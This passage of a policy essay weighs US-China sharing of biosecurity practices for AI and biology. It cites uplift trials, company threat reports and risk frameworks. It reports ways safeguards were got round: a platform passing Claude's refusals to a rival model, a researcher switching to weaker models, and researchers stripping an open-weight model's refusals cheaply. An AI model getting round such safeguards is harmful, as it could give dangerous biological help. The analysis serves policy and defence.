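# Sharing Biosecurity Practices Between the United States and China in the Age of AI

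## Biological risk, AI and the two rivals

Biosecurity is the set of measures that keep people from deliberately using biological materials, tools and knowledge to cause harm. They range from locks and staff checks in laboratories to rules on who may buy made-to-order DNA. In recent years they have come to include tests and filters on artificial intelligence (AI) models that can help with biology. A biosecurity practice is any one of these rules, procedures, tests or tools.

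Much of what biosecurity practices protect is in the United States and China. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes both countries as global leaders in bioscience and biotechnology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes them as the two leading powers in AI. They are also rivals, and Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced chips to keep an American lead in AI. An outbreak that began in one country could still spread to the other.

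The first question is whether the United States and China have enough common interest in preventing biological misuse to cooperate on it. The second is which practices, data and tools they can share without giving away trade secrets, exposing defences or spreading dangerous knowledge. A common interest settles little about what can be shared. Two governments can both want to stop a terrorist group and still have good reason to keep certain tests, lists of hazards or warnings to themselves. Other items are so harmless that sharing them requires hardly any common interest.

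### Accidents and deliberate harm

Biosafety is a related field that covers measures to prevent accidental infection or release, mainly in laboratories, such as protective clothing and sealed cabinets. It deals with accidents like a technician pricking a finger on a contaminated needle, whereas biosecurity deals with intentional acts, such as a technician stealing a sample to hurt somebody.

In daily work the two fields overlap heavily. The World Health Organization (WHO) treats them as a continuum, and in its *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), inventory control, restricted access and staff training belong to both. An accurate freezer inventory, for example, shows that a vial is missing whether somebody mislaid it or stole it. WHO's definition of biosecurity is therefore slightly wider than the one above and includes accidental loss of control over material. The guidance is also something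 the two countries already have in common. A scientist from China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention sat on the advisory group that helped develop it, an official from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sat on the editorial committee, and the US Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency helped fund the work.

Deliberate misuse can come from a state or from a non-state actor, meaning a person or group acting without a government's authority, such as a terrorist organisation. The two threats call for different kinds of cooperation. States that fear each other's weapons programmes need a way to check compliance, but the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, has no verification protocol, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out. Against non-state actors, neither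 government has to inspect the other. Each mainly has to make its own models, suppliers and laboratories hard to abuse, which is a smaller demand to make of a rival. American and Chinese experts who have discussed biosecurity together put preventing non-state misuse at the top of their joint list of priorities (NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, CACDA, 2026).

Non-state actors also differ from one another. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give a lone individual mainly information and troubleshooting help, but think that person would still lack laboratory skills. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to do more with the same information. An insider already has authorised access, which safeguards inside an AI model do little to address. Checks on laboratory staff probably do more.

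### Two kinds of AI model

Biosecurity specialists worry about two families of AI system: general-purpose models, which learn from broad data and can do a wide range of tasks, and biological models, which learn from biological data, such as genome sequences or protein structures, and do tasks in the life sciences. These definitions come from the glossary in INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which American, Chinese and Russian institutions all endorsed. INHR, an organisation with bases in Geneva and the United States, added the glossary because many terms in this field have no globally agreed meaning.

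The familiar chatbots are general-purpose models that explain papers, help plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that such information is already on the internet, but that a chatbot lets novices find it faster and tailors it to their situation. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources available to them. The evidence on the size of this uplift is mixed.

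Biological models produce designs and predictions, whereas chatbots give advice. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, can generate long new DNA sequences. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids, and RFdiffusion proposes new proteins that meet a stated requirement, such as attaching to a chosen target. Such models have helped researchers develop vaccines and treatments, so few people in the field want to suppress them.

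Chatbots and sequence models need different safeguards, which are measures that stop an AI system from giving dangerous help. A company can train a chatbot to decline dangerous requests and can filter the questions and answers. A sequence model takes in sequences rather than sentences, so it receives no stated request that it could refuse. Chan and colleagues conclude that protection must come from outside the model: developers can leave sensitive data out of the training set, check what the model produces and limit who may use it. Few developers do so. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguard. If an American company taught a Chinese one everything it knew about training chatbots to refuse, sequence models would be no safer.

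Developers are also combining general-purpose models with biological tools. A general-purpose model that can plan, run software and carry out a task in many steps (an "agent") can choose and operate a biological tool for somebody who could not have done so alone. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes two risks. Agents may lower the barriers to entry, so that more people can use existing capabilities, and they may raise the ceiling of harm, so that skilled people can do things that were previously out of reach. The first risk mainly concerns individuals and small groups, while the second concerns experts with resources, including those who work for states. Rivals will probably find the second risk harder to discuss.

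Many models in both families are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and adapt the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. This definition follows *Beyond the binary*, a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations. The report stresses that nobody can contain such a model after its release. The developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw access, and users can remove the safeguards.

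Many high-risk biological AI tools are open source, so they are already available in both countries and everywhere else. Chan and colleagues report an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. According to Bengio and colleagues, the analysts rated 23% of the advanced tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. That is about eight tools out of thirteen, a small number to generalise from.

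### Points at which to stop misuse

Several steps lie between a harmful plan and an outbreak, and different organisations can interrupt it at each one.

| Point | One practice there | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Capability evaluation before release | AI companies, with the cloud providers that run their models |
| The DNA supplier | Synthesis screening | Companies that make DNA to order, and makers of benchtop synthesis machines |
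| The laboratory | Reliability checks on staff | Universities, research institutes and firms that run laboratories |
| Disease detection | Testing of waste water for pathogens | Public-health agencies |

Capability evaluations in this area test whether an AI model can do tasks relevant to biological harm. The results can change how a company releases a model. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model in 2025 with added precautions, after tests did not settle whether the model could help with biological weapons. Each firm acted under its own written policy. A foreign government that wanted to learn how the firms made those decisions would have to ask them.

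Synthesis screening means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Chan and colleagues call it a critical control point because suppliers turn a design on a computer into a physical molecule. Screening works on designs from any source, including those made without AI.

WHO recommends that institutions screen people who handle the most dangerous material in laboratories, and continue to monitor and support them. Disease detection, the last step, prevents nothing by itself but lets doctors and officials respond sooner. It helps equally with natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks, so a health agency can use it without first determining who was to blame.

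Other organisations play a part without being responsible for any single step. Funders decide which research begins. Regulators can set minimum standards, although Chan and colleagues find no binding system for verifying either DNA synthesis or access to models. Security services hold information about who might attempt an attack but keep much of it classified, which is one reason outside researchers struggle to estimate the risk. INHR recommends, among other things, a single national office that would link the officials responsible for national security, disease control and AI security, and serve as the contact point for other governments.

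The division of labour leaves everyone with a partial view. A DNA supplier sees an order but not the chatbot conversation that may have preceded it, while the AI company sees the conversation but not what the laboratory received. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that no single entity can manage the risks of combined AI systems. That holds even within one country, where no rival is involved.

### What "sharing" covers

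Since so many organisations hold the practices, the phrase "the United States shares with China" can describe acts that have little in common:

- An AI company publishes the method by which it tests models for biological danger.
- An American DNA supplier and a Chinese competitor agree on a common standard for checking customers.
- A university trains visiting laboratory safety officers.
- A health agency sends data on an outbreak.
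- An intelligence service passes on a warning about a particular group.

A company that cooperates with a partner in a rival country may lose a trade secret and an intelligence service may expose a source, while a university risks very little. These institutions also face different rules. Bucknall and colleagues describe how academics who work with partners in a rival country may have to check them against sanctions lists and consult lists of export-controlled goods, and how companies in the United States must report certain foreign investments to a government committee. They call the way governments weigh the risks of dealing directly with each other "opaque".

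Contact between the two countries is uneven in the same way. Bucknall and colleagues reviewed AI ties up to early 2025 and found extensive cooperation between academics, some between companies and much less between governments. American and Chinese researchers collaborated more than those of any other pair of countries, including on AI safety. Microsoft Research Asia, founded in 1998, produced one of the standard techniques of modern AI in 2015. The two presidents did not discuss AI until a summit in 2023.

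Cooperation also varies in how closely the parties work together. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which the parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue a shared goal jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed that they intended to steer AI towards beneficial uses, without starting any joint project. For collaboration, they cite a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes.

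The United States and China have tried both coordination and joint work on nuclear issues. In November 2024 their leaders agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, a promise that each side carries out on its own. In 2016 the two countries jointly opened a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security outside Beijing, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI. Coordination requires less trust than joint work because each country can meet an agreed standard under its own law and with its own staff, without opening its systems to the other, but this also means that neither can easily tell whether the other has done what it said.

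The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* includes both coordination and collaboration. NTI and CACDA want mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's own laws, which would be coordination. They also want experts to develop standards together for overseeing dual-use research (research that could be used for harm as well as good), which would be collaboration.

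The statement came out of a Track II dialogue, meaning talks between experts from two countries who do not speak for their governments. NTI and CACDA held this one in Beijing in November 2025, with participants from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations. Such talks can continue when official ones stop, and in July 2026 NTI and its Chinese partners held a separate dialogue on nuclear security at the same centre outside Beijing. But participants cannot commit a ministry, a company or a laboratory to anything. The seven priorities in the joint statement are therefore good evidence of what informed people on both sides consider sensible, but much weaker evidence of what the two governments want.

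## Do the two countries share an interest in preventing biological misuse?

The argument for cooperation on biosecurity has four premises:

1. AI raises the chance that a non-state actor causes an outbreak.
2. The outbreak would harm both the United States and China.
3. A weakly guarded AI model in one country endangers the other.
4. Sharing biosecurity practices would change what the rival's developers do.

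*Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* (Goldsmith) reaches the usual conclusion that no state benefits from the unchecked spread of open-source biological AI, whatever weapons programmes individual states may run. The evidence so far supports this for diseases that spread from person to person, but is less clear for other biological threats. The weakest premise is that sharing biosecurity practices would change developers' behaviour, since a developer may know how to guard a model and still have little reason to do so.

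### Does AI make an outbreak more likely?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the most direct evidence, from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Half the participants could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual filters for dangerous biology. Neither group received a protocol or instructions on which materials to pick.

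The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of the chatbot group and 18.8% of the internet group would succeed. With so few successes in either group, they calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result does not show that chatbots are useless to novices.

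Their other results suggest a modest benefit. The chatbot group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant, and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial, and estimated that a chatbot multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Chatbots of that generation may therefore have given the average novice no help or more than doubled their success rate, but a tenfold gain looks very unlikely.

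The trial's tasks were easier than a real attempt would be, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. But the trial may also have understated the danger. Two in five people in the chatbot group never uploaded an image to the chatbot, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also studied only novices, who they suggest may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. An experienced biologist might therefore get more out of the same model. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

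For newer models, the public has to rely mostly on what the companies report. AI companies publish a "system card" with each major model, describing how they tested it. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic places the model at the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and below the higher one, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says that tests clearly showed the company's 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that the company can no longer give that assurance about current models. The trial included Claude Opus 4, so its results describe a generation that Anthropic had already judged too weak to help experts. The thresholds are a company's judgement of its own product, and they concern what a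 model can do, not whether anybody will use it to cause an outbreak.

The threat report also describes five cases of possible biological misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Three concerned viruses and two concerned venoms and toxins:

- A platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model.
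- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical.
- A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on another family of viruses in about an hour.
- Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to analyse or redesign toxins, largely with medical aims. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons.

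These cases show that trained scientists want American models for sensitive work and will go to some trouble to get them, but not that anyone was planning an attack. Everyone involved was a working scientist, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable. Its review of 30 days of use linked to institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation.

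None of the five cases involved a terrorist group or a lone amateur, the actors the first premise is about. Google has reported a closer case, in which a user tried to produce a guide to developing a biological weapon. It seems likely that AI raises the risk somewhat, probably more from people with laboratory training than from novices, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. That is enough to justify modest precautions, because a bad outbreak could kill a great many people, but it would be a poor reason to give a rival something valuable.

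### Would an outbreak harm both countries?

The United States and China almost certainly share an interest in preventing biological misuse that could spread a highly contagious disease. Travellers would carry the disease across borders before either government understood what was happening. Even an outbreak that stayed in one country could hurt the other through trade. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) relay a similar argument that a computer attack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would have worldwide effects comparable to those of the COVID-19 pandemic.

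The argument is weaker for other biological threats. Toxins do not spread from person to person, so an attack with one would mostly harm the people exposed to it. Goldsmith lists attacks on crops and livestock among the dangers of open biological models, but he describes the damage to food supplies as local or regional. A Chinese official could reasonably see an attack on American wheat as mainly an American problem. The common interest is therefore strongest for contagious human disease, and practices aimed at preventing it should be the easiest to agree on.

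A pandemic might harm one country more than the other, but nobody can predict how a new disease will spread or which country will cope better. It would therefore be reckless for a government with better hospitals and faster vaccine production to count on coming out ahead of its rival, even if it cared only about relative power.

Chinese writers also describe the danger as shared. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists biosecurity risks from AI, and the possibility that AI will help terrorist organisations, among problems that no country can solve alone. He proposes that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as technological competitors. He would begin with ways of classifying and assessing risks that many countries could accept. He thinks mutual transparency about nuclear weapons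 and other strategic capabilities is out of reach for now. Sun gives biosecurity only a phrase in his list, next to deepfakes and chatbots that invent facts, but discusses nuclear weapons for several paragraphs.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives more practical detail. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. It places biological threats among the dangers that call for "red lines", meaning outcomes that developers must treat as unacceptable, and lists checks on DNA orders as one way a society can protect itself. Both texts appeared in English, at least partly for foreign readers. They are good evidence that informed people in China take the risk seriously, but weaker evidence of how highly the government ranks it.

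### Does a weakly guarded model in one country endanger the other?

People can use a chatbot from almost anywhere, so one company's refusal does little good if another company's model will answer. The platform in Anthropic's report relied on this. If the more permissive model comes from one country, the danger to the other depends on how capable the model is and how easily people can access it.

The most detailed public comparison concerns Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers from Oxford, Brown, Imperial College London, Anthropic's fellowship programme and other institutions tested it against another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, and two American ones, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 454* (2026) that Kimi K2.5 had dual-use abilities similar to those of the American models in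 areas such as biology and computer security, but refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. In an automated audit, it also cooperated more with human misuse than the American models did.

The researchers then tried to remove the safeguards that Kimi K2.5 did have. One expert needed about ten hours and less than $500 of computing. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the model's refusal rate fell from 100% to 5%, and it kept nearly all of its abilities. Afterwards it gave detailed help with violent attacks and chemical weapons.

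The second result makes the first matter less. If someone can remove nearly all of an open-weight model's refusals for $500, better refusals add little protection against anyone who can do that work or find a copy someone else has altered. They would mainly stop people who use the model unaltered, which probably includes most amateurs. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the Kimi test as evidence that Chinese open models are riskier than American ones, but one model from one company is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

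The US government also tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its results measure general ability more than biological danger. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, but was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI measures the lag by combining scores from many tests into a single level of capability. The tests include programming tasks as well as expert questions in physics, chemistry and biology, so the lag in biology alone could be longer or shorter than eight months.

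In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the ability of another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores compare the models' abilities, not their safeguards. Because the tests covered only cyberattacks, they do not show how Kimi K3 would respond to a request about a pathogen.

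The lag between open and closed models may be shrinking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI found it narrowed in 2026 for computer attacks. If something similar holds for biology, models with the abilities that American companies now keep behind filters could be available for anyone to download within a year or so. An American lead would then only delay the danger, though the delay would give time to strengthen other defences, such as the screening of DNA orders.

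There are some limits to how much such a model would help a terrorist. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify, which for now favours well-resourced groups. But once a skilled team strips out the safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can run it without having to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues also argue that a new open-weight model adds little risk if people can already get the same help cheaply elsewhere. A Chinese model that matches what is already available is therefore less worrying than one that gives free access to an ability that every other company restricts.

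General-purpose models could also weaken restrictions on access to biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these models may increasingly use published papers and open-source software to reproduce some of what the tools do, or help users restore abilities that developers deliberately removed. A general-purpose model released in one country could therefore undo much of the benefit of a laboratory's careful restrictions in the other.

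China has as much reason to worry about American models. The most capable models are American, so a failure of their safeguards would give users more dangerous help than the same failure in a Chinese model. American companies also publish open-weight models. In its first month, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, had in its own first month, according to CAISI. The third premise therefore holds for both countries, and most strongly for open-weight models, which developers control least.

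### Would sharing change what developers do?

Sharing a safety practice helps only if the other side lacks it and would use it. There are reasons to doubt both.

Kimi K2.5 refused every HarmBench request before the researchers tampered with it, so Moonshot knows how to train a model to refuse. The model's weaker record on weapons questions might reflect a lack of specialist knowledge about which questions are dangerous. In that case, help from American biologists could improve it. Moonshot may instead have known which questions were dangerous but cared more about other things, and more knowledge would then make no difference. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right. MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour talks, say that experts in both countries already share a general understanding of harmful uses and reasonable countermeasures. They want governments to exchange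 more precise knowledge, such as the best ways for developers to find weaknesses in their own models by attacking them.

The framework by Tse and colleagues is further evidence that Chinese developers know the basics. It recommends that developers set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because they cannot recall an open model once it is released. It also recommends that they test what a hostile expert could get out of a model after altering it, and withhold any model that crosses a red line. Z.AI appears to have followed part of this advice. Citing dual-use risks, it released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, in a document it co-wrote, and it did eventually make the weights public. Still, the staged release suggests that at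 least one Chinese developer will accept some delay for safety.

Commercial incentives often work against such caution. The engineers behind the platform in Anthropic's report treated refusals as a defect and built a way around them, because their scientific customers disliked being blocked. A developer whose model refuses less can attract those customers. Sharing knowledge does not change that incentive, but pressure from regulators or large customers might. China's AI rules will probably influence Moonshot more than advice from California.

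A developer's model can also gain dangerous abilities before the developer has worked out how to safeguard it. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of covert distillation, which means training a model to imitate answers collected from another model on a large scale. It says that a copied model can help with dangerous biology even if few of the collected answers concern biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. If that is right, such laboratories need safety knowledge more than most, but Anthropic would be especially reluctant to help them. Anthropic made the attribution itself, and it competes with the firms it accuses.

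The other, technical objection is that even a willing developer cannot make a model's refusals last once its weights are public. Tse and colleagues report that small amounts of further training can undo current methods for making a model refuse or forget dangerous information, and that tests of these methods can make them look sturdier than they are. They consider it more durable to remove dangerous material from the data before training, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a text containing the answer.

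So American advice on training refusals would do little for Chinese open-weight models, though it could help with chatbots that companies run on their own servers. Advice on earlier decisions looks more useful: what to leave out of the training data, how to test a model assuming someone will tamper with it, and when to hold back the weights. These measures take effect before the developer loses control of the model. They also place a greater burden on the developer, which raises the problem of incentives again. The fourth premise is true of some practices and some developers, and there is no evidence yet that sharing has changed a Chinese company's decision about biological risk.

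### Suspicions about state weapons programmes

The two governments also suspect each other, though the discussion so far assumes that they mainly fear terrorists and criminals. In its annual reports on whether other countries keep their arms-control agreements, the US State Department has for several years raised concerns about biological research at Chinese military medical institutions that could have weapons uses. It also says that it cannot establish whether China got rid of the biological weapons programme that American officials believe it once had. The public reports contain little of the underlying evidence. China says it has never had such a programme. Chinese officials have made similar accusations against the United States, demanded answers about American military laboratories and American-supported laboratories abroad, and blamed the US government for the lack of a way to verify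 compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

Outsiders cannot settle these charges because, as NTI's Nathan Paxton points out, using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. The biological cases in Anthropic's report are ambiguous for the same reason. One project was planned for a military research institute, and in another a researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of toxins vague in official progress reports. That could be an attempt to hide a weapons project or the ordinary secrecy of state-funded research. Anthropic names China as the base in three of its six cases on conventional weapons, but it names no country in any of the biological cases, so those should not count as evidence against China.

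Even a government with a secret weapons programme would want to keep terrorists away from pathogens, as the Soviet Union presumably did. Suspicions about such programmes therefore leave the common interest in stopping non-state actors mostly intact, but they reduce what each side can safely reveal. If American officials think China may have a weapons programme, they will not want to show Chinese experts which pathogens their detection systems would miss. Safeguards on commercial models would do little to stop a state that can train its own models and employ its own virologists, so neither government can treat cooperation on safeguards as protection against the other.

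### The charge that Beijing exploits cooperation

Some American critics accept that the two countries face shared dangers but still oppose working with China on them. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, fellows at the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, make this case in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete* (2024). Their main example is a 2006 agreement for the American company Westinghouse to work with China on nuclear reactors. Over the following decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole Westinghouse's designs, and by 2020 China had its own state-owned competitor. They also accuse Beijing of helping North Korea evade sanctions that China had voted for, and of withholding information early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

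They expect Beijing to offer cooperation on AI safety in return for easier access to American technology and data. In their view, Beijing would then help write agreements that slow American companies down, break those agreements and ask for more concessions before complying. They conclude that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed".

This is a serious objection to some kinds of sharing. Westinghouse had valuable reactor designs, and an AI company that opened its systems to Chinese engineers would run a similar risk. The accusations of distillation, if true, show that Chinese laboratories want what American ones have. But the objection has much less force where there is nothing to steal. If an American company publishes its rules for handling biological risk, Beijing gains no proprietary technology and Washington makes no concession. The forecast also concerns what Beijing would demand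 in return, which American negotiators can refuse. The forecast would look much stronger if Chinese officials made talks on biosecurity conditional on access to advanced chips.

### How shutting China out could increase suspicion

Refusing to cooperate may also carry risks. In *Trump-Xi Summit* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Paxton argues that trying to keep China away from advanced AI could itself increase the danger of biological weapons. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on their interpretation of ambiguous signals than on objective facts, tend to assume the worst of a rival, and let suspicion in one area spread to others.

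Paxton applies this to what Chinese leaders now hear from the United States. Prominent Americans say that AI may become powerful enough to end humanity, and that China must not have it. Chinese leaders could take the exclusion as a threat, despite any reassurances from Washington. They might then reconsider whether the United States would seek biological weapons, especially if they saw no convincing American safeguards. A state that concludes its rival would seek such weapons may expand its own biological research in defence, and the rival may see that as preparation for an attack. Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma.

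Paxton presents this as a possibility and cites no Chinese official who reasons this way. Sun mentions no such fear in his article. Still, it is plausible, partly because Americans already read ambiguous Chinese research with the same suspicion. That gives the United States a reason to let China see how American companies guard their models, even if no Chinese developer copies the safeguards, and it gives China the same reason to be open about its laboratories. Under Paxton's argument, neither country would have to hand over its models, so much of what de la Bruyère and Picarsic want to protect could stay protected.

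## How to judge whether a practice is safe to share

Governments have to judge each biosecurity item separately, comparing how much sharing it would lower the risk of an outbreak with what they would lose by handing it over. A government could safely publish its vetting policy for laboratory staff, for example, but it would be reckless to show a rival which pathogens its detectors would miss. AI safety researchers have drawn up a useful list of possible losses, and biology adds another.

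### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which technical cooperation on AI safety could hurt a country that takes part:

- The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones, because a method that makes models safer may also make them more useful.
- The rival could gain more than its partner does, either from the results or from the knowledge and equipment it gets to use along the way.
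- A country could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. To estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks, for example, researchers need detailed knowledge of those networks.
- The rival could use the cooperation to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides build, or by misusing shared computers.

Capability spillover happens when safety work, as a side effect, makes a model more useful in general or for military purposes. A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. Developers can use this method to make a model decline dangerous requests, but also to make it more helpful to paying customers.

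How much a spillover matters to a government depends partly on who benefits. If a method improves every company's models equally, an American lead stays about the same, though the United States might have preferred to keep the gain to itself. The lead would narrow if the method mainly helped developers with few advanced chips.

Bucknall and colleagues don't claim their list is complete, and they leave the benefits of cooperation for others to study. A high risk is therefore a reason for care, but it isn't enough on its own to show that a government should refuse. They also write about AI safety as a whole, and biology is one topic among many.

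### Verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations

Bucknall and colleagues assess these risks in four areas of work. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a company's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Infrastructure is the equipment and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

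| Area | Capabilities everywhere | The rival's capabilities | Sensitive information | Opening to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Little risk where it only confirms known facts | Little risk if both sides already know the facts they check | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A hidden backdoor could let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols | Little risk, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides share that knowledge | Avoidable if the parties choose their topics with care | No access to AI systems, but countries may bend standards in their own favour |
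| Infrastructure | General-purpose tools could speed up other AI research, perhaps only slightly | Possible, but partners can more easily notice a rival's progress on a shared system | Depends on how much it builds on national systems | Partners could misuse computing power or tamper with software |
| Evaluations | Little direct risk, though a hard test can become a target | Some test techniques also improve models | High for topics such as cyberattacks, low for topics such as bias | Joint testing may require special access to models |

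They conclude that cooperating on verification and protocols is less challenging than cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against working on those too. They base these judgements on reasoning rather than measurements.

The case for protocols is more convincing, because people who write one together mostly agree on wording for things they all know and don't need access to each other's systems. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese organisations have promoted favourable standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and then enforced them on foreign companies in China. They consider such abuse the exception. The level of detail also matters. A manual explaining how to test for biological risk might reveal sensitive information, while a rule that developers must run such a test before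 release does not.

Verification usually confirms something a developer has already claimed, so it doesn't need to uncover anything new. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allow observation flights over their territory using sensors of an agreed resolution. To prevent backdoors, they suggest that partners develop verification tools openly and pay outsiders to find flaws.

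This favourable rating is less clear-cut for biology. Computer scientists are working on ways to tell whether a model learned from a particular dataset, which could help check that a developer left dangerous research out of a model's training data. But whoever runs the check would need a copy of that research. Using a method that is generally safe to share could therefore require the partners to exchange the material they want to contain.

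Evaluations are riskier to share, mainly because of elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best possible performance from a model. Testers need these techniques to find out how dangerous a model could be in skilled hands, but a developer can also use them to improve a product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and is now part of the standing instructions for some models. Somebody trying to build a dangerous ability can also use a scored test to check whether the attempt is working.

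These problems don't affect every evaluation. A test for biased answers requires no military or biological secrets. Testing software, such as the British AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, is also separate from the questions and techniques that testers put into it, so a government can share the software and keep the rest private. Ratings by area are therefore only a rough first guide to which practices are safe to share.

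### Information hazards, trade secrets and military advantage

The four risks mostly concern what a rival might gain or do. In biology, a government also has to worry about who the rival might tell and who might steal the information from the rival. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Its examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

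Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, points out that even without detailed data, a general idea may be enough for somebody with the right training. Public facts can also become more dangerous when experts draw attention to them, because an attacker has many options and doesn't know which are worth pursuing. A joint American and Chinese list of the biological threats that most worry both governments could save an attacker much of that search, even if every entry came from a published paper. But Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can make people more curious about it.

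His definition is broad enough to include commercial and military losses, but he gives those losses separate names. It helps to keep them apart, because different people suffer from each:

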